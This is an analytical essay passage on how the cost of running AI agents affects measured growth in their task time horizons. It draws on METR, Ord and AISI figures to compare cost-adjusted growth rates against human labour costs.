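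Kwa and colleagues set the token limit high enough for success rates to level off, which for most models happened far below the limit. The horizon is therefore roughly the best a model can do regardless of cost.

The scaffold also affects spending. Kwa and colleagues ran most models on a scaffold in which the model wrote a single command at each step. OpenAI's o1 ran on a different one, in which it proposed six actions at each step and scored each twice, and the scaffold then carried out the best.

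In a note on measuring agents in dollars, METR (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget. This matters little as long as extra spending stops improving agents' results at a cost well below that of human labour, but it matters more once results keep improving at costs similar to a person's pay.

### What agents cost at their horizons

Kwa and colleagues valued an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, based on salaries at Google. More than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would have cost. For a 110-minute task, that is less than about $26, compared with $263 for an engineer.

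This comparison leaves out failed runs. At a 50% success rate, an agent needs two attempts per success on average if attempts are independent, which doubles the cost. This doubling applies to every model at its own 50% horizon, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

It also leaves out the time people spend checking the work. When METR tried agents on real issues in its own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each run. If a maintainer could fix an issue by hand in 20 minutes, reviewing two runs would take seven minutes, about a third of that time.

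Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* argues that rising spending may explain part of METR's trend. Since GPT-2, models have grown 4,000-fold and generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though greater efficiency has offset some of the added cost. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the time the task takes a human. He read the costs off a METR chart of horizons at different levels of spending. The last column multiplies his hourly costs by the task lengths.

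| Agent | Horizon reached | Cost per hour of human time | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

On the same chart, a human engineer costs at least $120 an hour. Ord found that models with longer horizons tend to cost more per hour, and he considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

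The evidence is weaker than that, because Ord compared a handful of models by horizon and did not plot their costs against release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices, which Ord suspects made the newer models look several times too expensive. The hourly cost near the full horizon fell by about two thirds in less than four months between o3 and GPT-5, which share this problem.

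Ord's method may also overstate the cost of tasks at the horizon. A larger budget lengthens the horizon partly by letting the agent finish tasks much longer than the horizon. The budget may have to cover a four-hour task, but Ord divides it by a horizon of perhaps two hours.

Estimates from the token counts in METR's public data avoid this problem. By these estimates, successful runs on tasks near recent leading models' 50% horizons cost about 3% as much as human work, and this percentage has shown no upward trend as horizons have grown. The 3% may be too low, since agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of a given length, but this bias would hide a rising trend only if it had become stronger over time.

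### Dividing the horizon by the cost

At METR's original pace, the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. Assume, for illustration, that the cost of an attempt at the horizon doubles each year. The horizon per dollar then grows by a factor of

3.3 / 2 = 1.65 a year.

The continuous rate is ln(1.65) = 0.50, or 50% a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.50 = 1.38 years, or about 17 months. At that rate, AI agents would drop from first place on Farmer and Lafond's list to about the same level as transistors, behind DNA sequencing and hard disks.

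The measured costs give very different results. Horizon per dollar is the inverse of Ord's hourly cost, so it grows only when the hourly cost falls. If agents always cost 3% of human labour at their horizons and wages don't change, horizon per dollar doesn't grow, and AI agents rank last. If the hourly cost is rising, as Ord suspects, horizon per dollar is shrinking. But from o3 to GPT-5, horizon per dollar nearly tripled in under four months.

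Agents could still be improving even if their horizon per dollar stopped growing. If agents cost 3% as much as humans, one that completes one-minute tasks for 7 cents each has the same horizon per dollar as one that completes eight-hour tasks for $34 each. But horizons don't add up the way stored energy does, so paying for 480 one-minute tasks doesn't get an eight-hour task done.

### Horizons on a fixed budget

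A better adjustment estimates how fast the horizon would have grown if spending per attempt had stayed the same. Suppose that spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by e%. If k is the growth rate of the horizon and c the growth rate of spending per attempt, then

growth rate on a fixed budget = k − e × c.

Dividing the horizon by its cost is the special case where e is 1, meaning that doubling the budget doubles the horizon. In METR's tests, e is much smaller. GPT-5's cost per attempt rose about 25-fold between the two rows in the table while its horizon rose 2.7-fold, so e is ln(2.7) / ln(25), or 0.31. Ord treats a model's plateau as starting where e falls to 0.1.

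The next table applies the formula to METR's original pace (k = 1.19), again assuming that the cost of an attempt doubles each year (c = 0.69).

| Effect of spending 1% more (e) | Growth rate on a fixed budget | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119% | 7.0 months |
| 0.1% longer horizon | 112% | 7.4 months |
| 0.31% longer horizon | 97% | 8.5 months |
| 1% longer horizon | 50% | 17 months |

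In the first three rows, AI agents still rank first on every list of measured rates. They would lose first place only if costs rose much faster than twofold a year, or if extra spending helped much more than it did for GPT-5.

METR's public data also allow a check with measured costs. The horizon of models released since 2024 has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether successes count at any cost or only when they cost less than a quarter or a thirty-second of the human labour for the same task. These limits allow more dollars for longer tasks, so they test whether progress depended on agents becoming expensive relative to people, not how fast the horizon grows on a constant budget.

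AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives agents a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their horizons on cybersecurity tasks. With this limit, it expects Claude Sonnet 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI chose the limit to make results comparable over time, but says it leads to underestimates of what leading models can do. The cost of an attempt can still vary between models because their token prices differ.

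A larger token budget used to mostly add cost, with little effect on results. AISI explains that many models soon stopped making progress because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models gain far more from a larger budget. The Decoder, a news site, reports that no model AISI tested could solve one cybersecurity task, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is twelve times the limit in AISI's horizon estimates.

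A fixed limit can therefore hide progress on long tasks, and AISI warns that the gap between scores on small and large budgets can widen as models improve. The budget probably matters most for METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, because Kinniment and colleagues measured it partly on longer, more expensive tasks.

### Counting the cost of people and agents together

METR's proposed alternative, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so above this amount it makes more sense to pay people.

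METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors gave answers implying that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents on a record-holding program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR tested their final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across the models, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay for 20 hours of human work. A rise from zero has no percentage growth rate, so these results can't yet be ranked against other technologies.

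The experiment also shows that token prices alone could leave out most of the cost of machine learning research. Running experiments on graphics processors made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, though METR thinks its setup was inefficient.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

For AI agents, the closest equivalent to Farmer and Lafond's cost records is the price of completing tasks of a fixed length. That price can fall even while the cost of attempting the longest feasible tasks rises. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) quotes research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that a given level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while reaching the best available performance keeps getting more expensive.

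Adjusting for cost could raise AI agents' growth rate instead of lowering it, as an example from Ord's figures illustrates. The lowest hourly cost he found for o3 was $40, so reaching a 45-minute horizon cost at least $30 per attempt. Less than four months later, GPT-5 reached the same horizon for about $10. If that pace continued for a year, the price would fall about 40-fold, a continuous rate of more than 360% a year. However, two models with estimated prices can't establish such a trend.

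Prices at a fixed length can fall this fast because the last part of an agent's horizon is so expensive. A GPT-5 user who accepted a 45-minute horizon instead of a two-hour one would save 96% of the cost per attempt. If e is 0.31, an improvement that lengthens the horizon by 10% on a fixed budget also cuts the cost of reaching the old horizon by about 26%. In general, the price at a fixed length falls at the fixed-budget growth rate divided by e. That would be 97% / 0.31, or more than 300% a year, for the third row of the table above.

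This conversion assumes that a new model does the same things as the old one for less money. METR doubts that this is the only improvement, because new models also seem to complete tasks that earlier ones could hardly have completed at any price. It cites a study by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, which found that gains between generations come mainly from completing more kinds of tasks more reliably, and less from efficiency. A record of falling prices can't include these gains, because it can only begin once some agent can do the task.
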